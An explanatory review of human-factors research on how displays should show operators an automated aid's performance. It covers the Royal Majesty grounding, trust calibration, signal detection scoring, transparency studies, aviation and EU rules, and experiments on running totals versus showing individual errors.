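# Showing operators how well automation performs without causing undue distrust

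## Why operators need to know how well automation performs

Machines now do much of the detecting, advising and deciding that people once did themselves. For example, an autopilot holds a ship on its track, and a program checks whether the pills in a bottle match the prescription. Such a system is called an automated aid, and the person who uses it, the operator, usually keeps some responsibility for the result. No aid is right every time, so the operator has to judge when to go along with it and when to step in, which requires some idea of how well it performs. Researchers in human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies people at work with machines, have long asked what a display should show the operator about an aid's performance.

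Operators can trust automation too much or too little, and a shipping accident is the standard example of trusting it too much. The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston about noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellite signals and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using speed and heading, with no correction for wind or current. The autopilot steered by the receiver's positions and was not programmed to detect the switch. Nobody on the bridge noticed for more than 34 hours. The ship drifted west-southwest and, at 10:25 the next evening, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles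 from where its officers thought it was. Nobody died, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver did signal the fault, but the signal was easy to miss. It chirped for one second and then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in very small characters on a screen three inches high, in the chart room behind the console where the officer on watch sat. The map on the console kept showing the ship on its track. The officers plotted the ship's position on the chart every hour, but they took it from the same receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the map. An alarm that compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own estimate did not sound, because both now used the same speed and heading data. A separate radio navigation receiver, Loran-C, was working, but the second officer regarded it as a backup for use if the GPS failed. When he could not find an expected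 buoy, he told the master he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights and later blue and white water dead ahead, and he acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation among the probable causes, along with poor training and poor design. It suggested that the overreliance arose because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the officers may have concluded that they no longer needed a second source. That was a reasonable view of the system's average performance, but the officers did not notice when it stopped performing that well.

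Operators can also err in the other direction, by rejecting automation that would help. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, compares the Royal Majesty with the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School described in a 1988 book, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefit. These operators had once walked the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process. Computerization moved them into a soundproof glass control room above it, where the meters gave them different information from what their senses had given them. One interviewee compared working with the computer to "driving down the highway with your lights out". The mills are weaker evidence than the ship, because interviews are a more reliable guide to how people felt about the controllers than to the harm done by rejecting them. The evidence from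 the mills is also mixed. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that some mill workers depended on a machine they did not trust, while others came to rely on it so fully that they could not recognize a problem on the floor unless it appeared on their screens.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed problems with automation on missing feedback rather than on automation itself. In 1985, an outer engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot silently compensated until it reached its limit, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman suggested that a human first officer at the controls would have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", long before reaching that limit.

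Feedback of this kind describes the system's present state, whereas performance feedback shows how often, or on which occasions, the automation or the operator was right. A loud and lasting alarm would have alerted the Royal Majesty's officers soon after they left port. It would probably have done less for a mill worker who doubted that the controller could do the job at all. That worker needed to know how the controller's results compared with those achieved by hand.

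### Trust, reliance and the ways they fail

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that the automation will help to reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose if things go wrong. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for ratings. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the automation's output, which researchers measure by recording what people do. In Lee and See's model, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an autopilot but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A change in trust ratings is therefore weak evidence of a change in reliance.

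The usual names for the two failures, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when that makes results worse, as on the Royal Majesty. Disuse is failing to rely on it when that would make results better. Both depend on what the operator would otherwise have done. Someone who is right 60% of the time should rely on an aid that is right 70% of the time, but the same reliance is misuse by someone who is right 80% of the time and could have done the job alone.

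Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Good calibration may therefore mean low trust if the automation is poor. A display that raises everyone's trust ratings improves calibration only if those ratings were too low before.

Not knowing how well automation performs is only one source of misuse and disuse. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) distinguish three sources in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*. Operators may not realize that they can choose between the automated and the manual way. They may misjudge the worth of one or the other (an "appraisal error"). Or they may judge correctly and knowingly take the worse option. Performance feedback bears most directly on appraisal errors. It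 provides little new information to an operator who already knows that the aid is better but works by hand out of pride or a wish to stay responsible.

Feedback comes in two forms. Trial-by-trial feedback follows each decision and shows whether that decision was right. Cumulative feedback gives a running or final total over many decisions, such as "180 correct out of 200". Either form can cover the aid, the operator or both.

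### How to score an aid

To say how good an aid is, researchers commonly use signal detection theory, which treats each case as either containing a signal or not. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025), a study of AI that recognizes pills, applies it to the filling of prescriptions. The signal is a dispensing error, and there are four possible outcomes:

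| | The aid flags the bottle | The aid stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The bottle is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The bottle is right | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 200 bottles are wrong and 100 are right. The aid flags 90 of the wrong bottles and 10 of the right ones, so it makes 10 misses and 10 false alarms, or 20 errors. A pharmacist checking by eye flags 80 of the wrong bottles and 20 of the right ones, for 40 errors.

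The theory separates two factors behind such counts, sensitivity and the response threshold. Each bottle gives the checker some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong bottles give more on average than correct ones, but the amounts overlap. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It measures how well a person or system tells signals from noise. The response threshold is the amount of evidence at which the checker says "wrong". *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* (2020), a study of simulated flight-path decisions, describes it as an implicit decision threshold, above which a person answers yes and below which they answer no.

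Sensitivity follows from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The aid's d' is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56, and the pharmacist's is about 1.68.

If the designer lowers the aid's threshold, the aid flags bottles on less evidence. With the same d', it might catch 97 of the wrong bottles and mistakenly flag about 25 of the right ones. Total errors rise from 20 to 28, although the aid distinguishes right bottles from wrong ones exactly as well as before. The total counts both kinds of error equally, but a missed bottle can harm a patient, while a false alarm only requires a second look. The lower threshold may therefore be better, and the pharmacists' study favours a low one for that reason.

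The count also doesn't show how common the signal is. If only 10 of the 200 bottles are wrong, the original aid catches 9, misses 1 and mistakenly flags 19 of the 190 right ones. It still makes 20 errors and is still 90% accurate, but a pharmacist who checks its 28 alarms will find nothing wrong in 19 of them. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace them to designers who set the threshold without considering how rare the condition is. The pharmacists' study cites research in which false alarms typically lower trust less than misses do. Both claims can be true, because when signals are rare, false alarms can outnumber misses so heavily that they do more damage in total, even if each one does less.

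Alarm research divides operators' responses in the same way. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, in a narrower sense than the general one, means not acting when no alarm sounds.

Researchers also apply the method to operators' use of advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an aid recommended Plan A, and participants could accept it or choose Plan B. A hit was choosing Plan A when it was correct, and a correct rejection was choosing Plan B when the advice was wrong. d', calculated from these choices, measures how well people tell good advice from bad, and a separate bias score measures their readiness to agree. Someone who accepts all the advice scores every possible hit but has a d' of zero.

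### Twenty errors against forty

In the earlier example of 200 bottles, the aid makes 20 errors and the pharmacist, checking by eye, makes 40. A pharmacist who always follows the aid therefore halves the number of errors. But a pharmacist who is told the outcomes sees only the aid's 20 errors, not the 40 they would have made by eye.

The pattern of errors makes this worse. If the aid and the pharmacist err independently, both are wrong on 4 bottles, only the aid on 16, and only the pharmacist on 36. So on 16 of the aid's 20 failures, the pharmacist can truthfully think "I would have got that one". The 36 bottles on which the aid is right and the pharmacist would have been wrong can be identified only if someone has recorded both answers.

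Joint performance, the result that operator and automation achieve together, could in principle be better than either alone, but only if their errors differ. The aid and the pharmacist are both wrong on only 4 bottles, so a judge who always chose the correct answer when either gave it would make only 4 errors. If the pharmacist had also been wrong on all 20 bottles that the aid got wrong, no way of choosing between their answers could bring the total below 20.

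Overruling the aid only some of the time can still produce more errors than always following it. The aid and the pharmacist disagree on 52 bottles. If the pharmacist overrules the aid on a quarter of these, picked at random, he or she corrects 4 errors and introduces 9, finishing with 25 errors, 5 more than the aid would have made alone. Overruling reduces errors only if the pharmacist is right more than half the time when doing so. That requires some ability to recognize when the aid is likely to be wrong, and an overall accuracy figure does not help with that.

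Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, note that operators often rely too little on alarm systems, so that the joint sensitivity of person and machine is lower than that of the alarm system alone. One hypothesis is that people compare their trust in the system with their confidence in themselves and go with whichever is higher. If so, they can err by misjudging either the system or themselves. A pharmacist may judge the aid fairly and still overrule it too often because they don't know about the 40.

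### The design problem

Without a record of outcomes, the pharmacist cannot find out that the aid errs half as often. But a full record includes the aid's 20 failures, and trial-by-trial feedback shows them one at a time. If people give a vivid failure more weight than an uneventful success, the information that should encourage them to use the aid may discourage them instead. Hiding failures also causes problems, because an operator who never sees any has little reason to keep checking the aid and no way to learn where it is weak.

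Norman wrote in 1989 that "we do not yet know how" to present feedback appropriately, though he ruled out giving every instrument its own alarm. People who have studied the question since then fall into roughly four camps.

One view is that operators should see the automation's full record, including its errors, because their trust can match its abilities only if they know what it gets right and wrong. Another, which grew out of experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, is that operators should see running totals but not individual errors. A third is that they should see errors together with their causes, so that a failure in one kind of case does not make them distrust the automation in all the others. The last is that they should see system confidence, the automation's own estimate of how likely a particular output is to be correct, so that they know before acting which outputs to doubt.

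## The view that operators should see the full record, errors included

People who want operators to see an automated aid's whole record judge a display by whether operators' trust matches the aid's performance, not by how much they trust it. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." A pharmacist whose aid makes 20 errors in 200 bottles should rely on it more than a pharmacist whose aid makes 60, but neither can judge how much to rely on it without learning about the errors. Hiding the errors might raise trust in both aids, but it would leave the pharmacist with the less accurate aid worse off.

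Operators who lack this evidence still form an opinion from whatever they can see or hear, much of which has little to do with how well the system works. Lee and See cite research in which cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust an interface more, and a study in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when its advice came with detailed pictures. In experiments on alarms, people responded more slowly after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms happened counteracted the delay.

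### From the display to reliance and back

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop, in which each decision to rely on the automation affects the evidence available for the next decision. The loop starts with the display, because operators can seldom watch the automation directly. They use the display, along with reputation and gossip, to form beliefs about the automation's performance (what it does and how well it has done it), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

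These beliefs feed the operator's trust, which Lee and See regard as a feeling as well as a calculation. Trust, workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation and the operator's confidence in working by hand together determine whether the operator intends to rely on the automation. The operator acts on that intention unless something prevents it, such as a mistake in setting up the system. The automation then runs, and the display shows the result, which gives the operator new evidence for forming beliefs.

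Some of the support for this model comes from simulated plants. In a 1994 study by Lee and Moray, an equation in which trust adjusts gradually to events accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. An operator's current reliance therefore depends on the automation's earlier performance as well as its present performance.

Lee and See want a display to promote both good calibration, meaning that trust matches capability, and high resolution, meaning that trust distinguishes precisely between levels of capability. If an operator rates their trust at 6 out of 10 for an aid that is right 60% of the time and 7 for one that is right 95% of the time, their trust has poor resolution, because a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust.

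Trust has high temporal specificity if it follows moment-to-moment changes in the automation's capability, and low temporal specificity if it reflects only long-term changes. The trust of the Royal Majesty's officers had low temporal specificity. Functional specificity is the degree to which people trust particular functions or modes rather than the system as a whole. People can trust parts of a system separately. In simulated plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

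These distinctions explain why supporters of this view want more than a single accuracy figure. A figure of 90% can help an operator with calibration, and figures for several aids can help with resolution. But an average doesn't show whether the errors all came from one function or all occurred last night. To see that, the operator needs a record of when and where each error occurred.

### How distrust keeps itself going

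Operators who distrust a controller may never see evidence that would change their minds, because they switch it off and so cannot observe how it performs. If engineers then improve it, the operators do not see the improvement and have no new reason to switch it on. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust does not fully recover when a controller becomes more reliable. It may also explain why some people run a plant entirely by hand and others entirely on automatic, since a small difference in initial trust can determine whether an operator tries the automation, sees it work and comes to trust it more. Operators also check highly trusted automation less often, so they may go on trusting it through occasional faults.

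How hard it is for operators to get over their distrust of automation depends on what the automation does. An operator who ignores an aid that marks possible targets on a screen can still see whether the marks were right. But an operator who runs a pump by hand gets no such evidence about its automatic controller.

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, model a similar process as a matter of memory. Their simulated operator stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. How readily experience *i* comes to mind depends on its activation:

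A<sub>i</sub> = log(Σ t<sub>j</sub><sup>−d</sup>) + noise

Here t<sub>j</sub> is the time since the *j*th occurrence of the experience, and *d* sets how fast memories fade, so frequent and recent experiences count most. The simulated operator forms an expectation by blending remembered outcomes, giving more weight to those from situations like the present one. It relies on the automation if it expects better results from it than from the alternatives. The researchers based the model on a search task in which people chose between an automated assistant that gave an instant cue, right 70% of the time, and a human commander whose cue was always right but took five seconds. The model's estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to people's ratings.

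In such a model, an operator who always chooses the commander adds no new outcomes for the assistant, while the old ones fade. A display of the assistant's results could supply new outcomes, if people learn from results on a screen much as they learn from their own experience.

To break the loop, a display has to show results from occasions when the operator did not rely on the automation. This is fairly easy with an aid that gives advice, because the aid can answer every case, whether or not anyone uses the answer. The system can then log that answer beside the operator's own and the outcome. Such a log would also identify the 36 bottles in the earlier example that only the aid got right. It is harder with a pump controller, because the controller's actions would have changed the state of the plant. The designer would need a simulation, trial runs or the record from another crew's shifts.

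### What Lee and See recommend

Lee and See use the model to recommend that designers show the automation's past performance and how that performance depends on the situation. Designers should also show how the automation works by displaying intermediate results that operators can understand, simplify its algorithms where possible, and present its purpose and range of application in terms of the operator's goals. Training should cover the automation's expected reliability and the situations that change it. Lee and See suggest that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes be the better choice if operators can understand it well enough to rely on it appropriately.

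Some evidence supports telling operators that automation is imperfect. In one study, pilots used a display that predicted aircraft paths but was only partly reliable. Knowing about its unreliability helped them calibrate their trust and divide their attention appropriately between the predictions and the raw data. In another, training helped people adjust their trust in air traffic control aids whose reliability varied with the situation. An early warning may also prevent disappointment, since people who expect perfection may abandon an aid when it errs.

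This evidence supports telling operators that an aid is imperfect, and when. It gives weaker support for showing them each error, which these studies did not test. Lee and See call their guidance tentative. They also warn that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust, because specific instances and striking images affect feelings more strongly than abstract data. This is the main worry of those who prefer running totals.

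### Norman and silent automation

Norman came to a similar position by studying accidents and near-accidents. He argued that automation causes trouble when it is capable enough to take over a task but not capable enough to handle every abnormality, or to keep the crew informed as a colleague would. One example is the China Airlines autopilot, which silently corrected for a failing engine. Another comes from a report an airline captain filed with NASA in 1987. Soon after the plane levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer remarked that one fuel tank was draining, although he was feeding all three engines from a different tank. The captain sent him to look at the wing and then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, and the autopilot had been quietly keeping the plane level as the imbalance grew to about 2,000 pounds.

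The crew technically had the information already, because the autopilot steers by moving the same wheel that the pilots use, and anyone in the cockpit could have seen it turning. Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA flight simulator, where the second officer again missed the wheel's position even though he had read the incident report. Designers cannot assume that operators will notice information just because it is in view.

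One of Norman's cases involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed while landing on Cape Cod after its captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer said the approach was too low and got no reply, but the silence did not alarm him because this captain rarely replied. United Airlines had earlier tested the same situation in a simulator. Captains feigned subtle incapacitation, and 25% of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman concluded that the danger comes from a lack of feedback, whether a machine or a person is at the controls.

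He also suggested that designers leave feedback out because the automation does not need it. The designer's job is finished when the controller works, and the operator needs the feedback only when something goes wrong.

Norman's argument concerns the automation's present state, so it supports only part of the case for a full record. An autopilot that has to correct more and more is approaching its limit, and displaying that trend would help the crew adjust their trust as the autopilot's capability changes, which an average cannot do. But none of his cases shows that a count of past errors would have helped the crew.

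### What standards and the law require

Official aviation guidance partly supports this view. The FAA, which regulates US civil aviation, included a chapter on automation in the 2003 edition of its human factors design standard. Under the standard, designers must make automation failures unambiguously obvious and tell users about malfunctions, potential failures and declines in performance. They should also keep users continually aware of what each automated system is doing and whether it is working properly. The standard calls automation that gives poor feedback "silent" and warns that its behaviour may surprise users.

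The FAA also notes in its standard that higher trust is not always better, because complacent users may overlook errors, and that designers need to correct the false belief that automation is perfect. Users should also know that false alarms are inevitable, particularly when the condition is rare. Without that warning, the pharmacist in the earlier example, who found most of the alarms to be false, might conclude that the aid is broken. But the standard relies on training to teach users how reliable the automation is under specific conditions, so a display could satisfy all these rules about failures and feedback without ever showing how often the system has been right.

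The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to disclose how accurate the systems are. Under Articles 13 and 15, the instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy, the relevant metrics, and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but the article has no equivalent clause about relying on it too little.

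These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Even then, the law will not give operators a full record. The declared accuracy comes from the provider's own testing, and the instructions go to the organization that deploys the system, so operators may never read them. The figure also may not hold for the cases they handle. A hospital or an employer could check this by keeping its own count of errors, but the Act does not require the operator's display to show one.

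### The cost in attention

Anything on a display competes with the job for the operator's attention. Norman conceded that attempts at feedback in his day tended to "irritate as much as they inform", like a back-seat driver who second-guesses every action. The FAA standard forbids automation that takes significant attention away from the user's primary task. Lee and Seppelt, in the handbook chapter *Human Factors in Automation Design*, warn that excessive or badly presented feedback can increase the operator's workload and undermine the benefits of the automation.

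Designers can avoid some of this burden by using senses that the task leaves free. Lee and Seppelt describe an experiment in which pilots with visual alerts detected 83% of the changes in a cockpit system's mode, while pilots who felt a vibration on the wrist detected all of them. The vibration did not interfere with their visual tasks. Drivers using cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead noticed failures sooner when a display at the edge of their vision showed how close the system was to its limits. Neither method can convey much detail, so operators would still have to read a record of errors. That may matter less because they could read it before a shift or between tasks.

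A larger body of experiments concerns transparency, which usually means showing operators what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 such experiments, and eight of them used the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. Chen and colleagues introduced this model in 2014. Its three levels correspond to three stages in understanding a situation, which are perceiving it, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next. One of the experiments applied them to a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers:

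| Level | What the display shows | In the robot's display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The automation's current state, goals and plans | The resources it has left |
| 2 | The reasoning behind its actions | Its priorities as it follows the squad |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, often with their uncertainty | The effect on its future resources |

Researchers normally add each level of transparency to the ones before it, so the most transparent display also shows the most information. These experiments are therefore a good test of the objection about attention, but a less direct test of the full-record view, because the displays mostly explain what the automation is doing now rather than count its past errors.

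The evidence on workload is fairly reassuring. Van de Merwe and colleagues found an increase in workload in only two of the studies that measured it, and no effect or a reduction in the others. In one of the two, people looked at the display for longer when it contained more symbols. In the other, most of the increase was in "physical workload", which the experimenters put down to having more text to read.

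The effect of transparency on performance depended on the operator's task. When operators accepted or rejected the automation's proposals, greater transparency generally helped them accept more of the correct ones and reject more of the wrong ones, although in one study they took longer to respond. Operators who supervised automation and could step in also tended to do better with greater transparency, while those who only monitored it gained little. The reviewers caution that 12 of the 17 studies used people without expertise in the task, and that samples ranged from 10 to 176.

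Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator for *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019). According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the operators responded faster to faults and reported less workload when information about automatic activity appeared next to the components concerned, supported by further displays and spoken messages. The experimenters then gave operators two extra displays for monitoring an automated agent that ran the whole plant. The operators reported no more workload than before, but they detected fewer deviations in the plant's processes and checked the system's information less often. The extra displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant itself. If so, workload ratings can fail to reveal a loss of attention to the plant, and where information appears matters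 as much as how much of it there is.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average effect size, which usually expresses the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The most favourable figures for transparency come from Sargent and colleagues, who analysed 81 studies in 2023. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use and Corresponding*, a master's thesis, reports their results:

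| Effect of more transparency on | Overall | Routine work | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Reliance | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The large fall in errors is the best evidence that operators can use the extra information. The results for trust are harder to interpret. If transparency made trust more appropriate, it should raise trust and reliance most when the automation works and lower them when it fails. Instead, both rose more in the failure conditions, where errors fell less than half as much. Perhaps operators could see what had gone wrong and still use the parts that worked, which would fit with their making fewer errors. But the figures are also consistent with a display that makes people trust the automation more whether or not they should.

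In the slides for *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) was much more sceptical. Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, but they differed so much in what they disclosed, and to whom, that Rajabiyazdi asks whether researchers are comparing "apples to bananas". One analysis was therefore restricted to ten comparable studies. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi's summary of the work, concludes that these do not show that transparency improves task performance on average. Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students used an aid that diagnosed the condition of hydraulic parts, and found no evidence that showing the aid's reasons improved their performance, trust, reliance or workload.

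Ten studies can easily miss a real effect, so this result does not refute the favourable one. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet checked for publication bias or combined the results on trust and workload. But a large average effect across very different displays does not reliably predict how well a new display will work. Designers have good reason to expect some benefit where operators must judge proposals, but much less reason to expect it everywhere.

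The operator also needs time to use the information. Lehman (2019), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding and Operator*, found that participants trusted a more reliable aid more, but explanations changed neither their trust nor how often they handed a task over to it. Lehman suggests that the main task may have kept them too busy to use anything beyond the aid's recommendation. Participants also preferred to keep control even when the automation was highly reliable, and as a result ran out of time on some tasks.

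Testing what Lee and See call resolution requires varying both the reliability of the automation and the amount of information about it, and few experiments have done so. Of the four earlier ones Short describes, two found that transparency did not change the effect of reliability on trust. In a simulated coffee factory, Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017) found that more information strengthened that effect, as the full-record view predicts. Gegoff and colleagues (2024) found the reverse with an aid that advised on missions for uncrewed vehicles. People lost less trust in the unreliable aid when its display was more transparent. Although this looks like poorer resolution, people with the more transparent display were also more accurate and less likely to reject the unreliable aid's good advice. They may have trusted it more because they could see when it was wrong.

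Short's own two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, are consistent with this. Participants used snowfall forecasts that were 70% or 90% reliable to decide whether to close a school, with or without seeing the raw data behind the forecasts. The data tended to help most with the less reliable forecasts. Participants relied on the more reliable forecasts less than they should have.

*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested whether a message could correct trust directly. Participants judged automated advice on uncrewed vehicle missions, and those whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but a more transparent display did. That display gave them more information to check the advice against, and it also helped them decide faster and reduced the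 workload they reported.

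## The view that displays should give running totals and keep single errors out of sight

A full record helps only if operators can judge it fairly, and supporters of running totals doubt that they can, because someone who watches an aid fail may give that failure more weight than it deserves. They want the display to count every error without identifying any of them. The pharmacist in the earlier example would learn that the aid had made 20 errors, compared with 40 for checks by eye, but not which bottles the aid got wrong. The idea comes from experiments that Mary Dzindolet, Hall Beck, Linda Pierce and others ran around 2000, in which students looked for soldiers in photographs.

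### Finding a soldier in three-quarters of a second

In the task described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), students viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, each for about three-quarters of a second. About half the slides contained one soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees, and the rest showed only terrain. The students said whether a soldier was there and rated their confidence. The researchers told them that their aid, a "contrast detector", was a program that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. It showed a red circle for "present" and a green one for "absent".

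*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* reports results for one version of the task, in which the aid answered before the student did. The 91 students viewed 226 slides, either alone or with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The researchers measured misuse by the students' error rate on slides where the aid was wrong, which was 0.27, and disuse by their error rate on slides where it was right, which was 0.13. The misuse rate was higher than the disuse rate with all three aids, although the students knew how accurate their aid was.

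These are rates, however, and the number of errors also depends on how often the aid is wrong. Over 200 slides, an aid that is right 90% of the time gives 20 wrong answers and 180 right ones. At the reported rates, students would accept about 5 of the wrong answers and reject about 23 of the right ones. With the 60% aid, they would accept about 22 wrong answers and reject about 16 right ones. These counts are rough, because the researchers calculated the rates across all three aids and from confidence ratings as well as answers. But they show that "misuse prevailed" does not mean that misuse caused most of the errors.

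In the other version, students gave their answer and confidence rating before seeing the aid's answer. After the last slide, the researchers told some students how many errors they and the aid had made. Each student then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer.

Disuse now prevailed. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% chose their own answers. In a 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% did so after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. Dzindolet and colleagues report that in a 2000 experiment, students disused the aid less when they received feedback on its superior performance after each trial, at the end, or both. Some disuse remained, but because feedback after each trial was among the kinds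 that helped, seeing single outcomes cannot always be harmful.

The researchers attribute the switch from misuse to disuse to the order of the answers. When the aid answers first, people may accept its answer instead of looking carefully themselves. This explanation is plausible, but the two versions also measured different things. One recorded an answer to every slide, while the other recorded a single choice about whose answers would count. A student might follow the aid on many slides and still prefer to be paid for their own answers.

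That preference also cost students little. If the aid made 20 errors in 200 and the student made 40, as in the pharmacy example, then on average the aid would get nine out of ten answers right and the student eight. A student who chose their own answers over the aid's would therefore lose an average of 50 cents in coupons.

### Why people chose themselves

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed a framework to explain these results, which combines three kinds of influence on reliance. The cognitive influence is automation bias, which here means the temptation to use an aid's answer as a shortcut when the aid answers first.

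The social influence is how operators' trust in the aid compares with their confidence in themselves. The researchers argue that the aid's reliability matters only through this comparison, so raising it from 75% to 85% should make no difference to someone who believes they are right 90% of the time. People tend to overrate themselves, and they also tend to expect too much of an aid before they have used it.

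The motivational influence is how much effort people are willing to make. They try less hard, and so lean towards using the aid, if they think it can manage without them, if their result will hardly affect the final outcome, or if the work is tiring, dull or one of many tasks. Large rewards and penalties make effort worthwhile and so push people towards working by hand. The researchers therefore expected disuse to be the greater danger in combat, and they mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers reported turning off their automated systems. But they predicted that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in their own experiments. Both predictions could hold only if high stakes sometimes make people compare more carefully and sometimes just make them try harder, and the framework does not cover when each would happen.

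The social part of the framework gives a good reason to show totals. Operators who compare the aid's performance with their own need a total for each, and a display can provide both. The operator's own total may be more useful, since people who overrate themselves have little else to correct them.

But the students' written reasons suggest that many were not making this comparison, or not only this one. In one experiment, 23% of the participants justified their choice by saying they trusted the aid less than themselves. Among students who had learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, 71% pointed out that choosing the aid would not earn them more. That is true, but choosing themselves would not earn them more either, and the researchers suspect that choosing oneself gives a feeling of control. Others felt obliged to rely on themselves. One student wanted the coupons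 to depend on their own performance because "it seems more 'fair' to me". About 17% of those with an automated aid gave reasons of this kind, compared with 44% of those whose aid was another person.

Running totals do little to change the behavior of operators who know the aid is better but still don't use it, which Beck and colleagues call an action error. *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task* reports a later experiment on one cause of such errors. Some operators were highly invested in their unaided performance, while others could rely on another person or on automation. The invested operators showed more disuse and less misuse. The researchers call this a John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A display that compares "you" with "the aid" could encourage such rivalry, although the experiment did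 not test that.

### The condition that worked

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues used the soldier task in three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

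Study 2 separated information about the aid's overall performance from information about its answer on each slide, which usually arrive together. Some students received continuous feedback showing that the aid was outperforming them. Some could not see the aid's individual answers, so they never saw it make a mistake. At the end, each student chose whether to rely on the aid's answers or their own. Reliance was appropriate only among students who both received the continuous feedback and could not see the aid's errors.

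The researchers attribute this to the effect of obvious errors. The slides that are hard for the aid differ from those that are hard for a person, so the aid sometimes answers "absent" when the student has plainly seen a soldier. The student concludes that an aid that fails on such an easy slide cannot be much use on a hard one. When the aid finds a soldier the student missed, its answer looks wrong, and without feedback on whether it was right, the student may count it as another error. Later experiments tested the effect of obvious errors with aids designed to make errors on easy slides.

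The researchers therefore advised giving operators continuous feedback on how well the aid performs but keeping its obvious errors from them. Operators could still see bad performance, because the running totals would show if an aid made twice as many errors as its operator.

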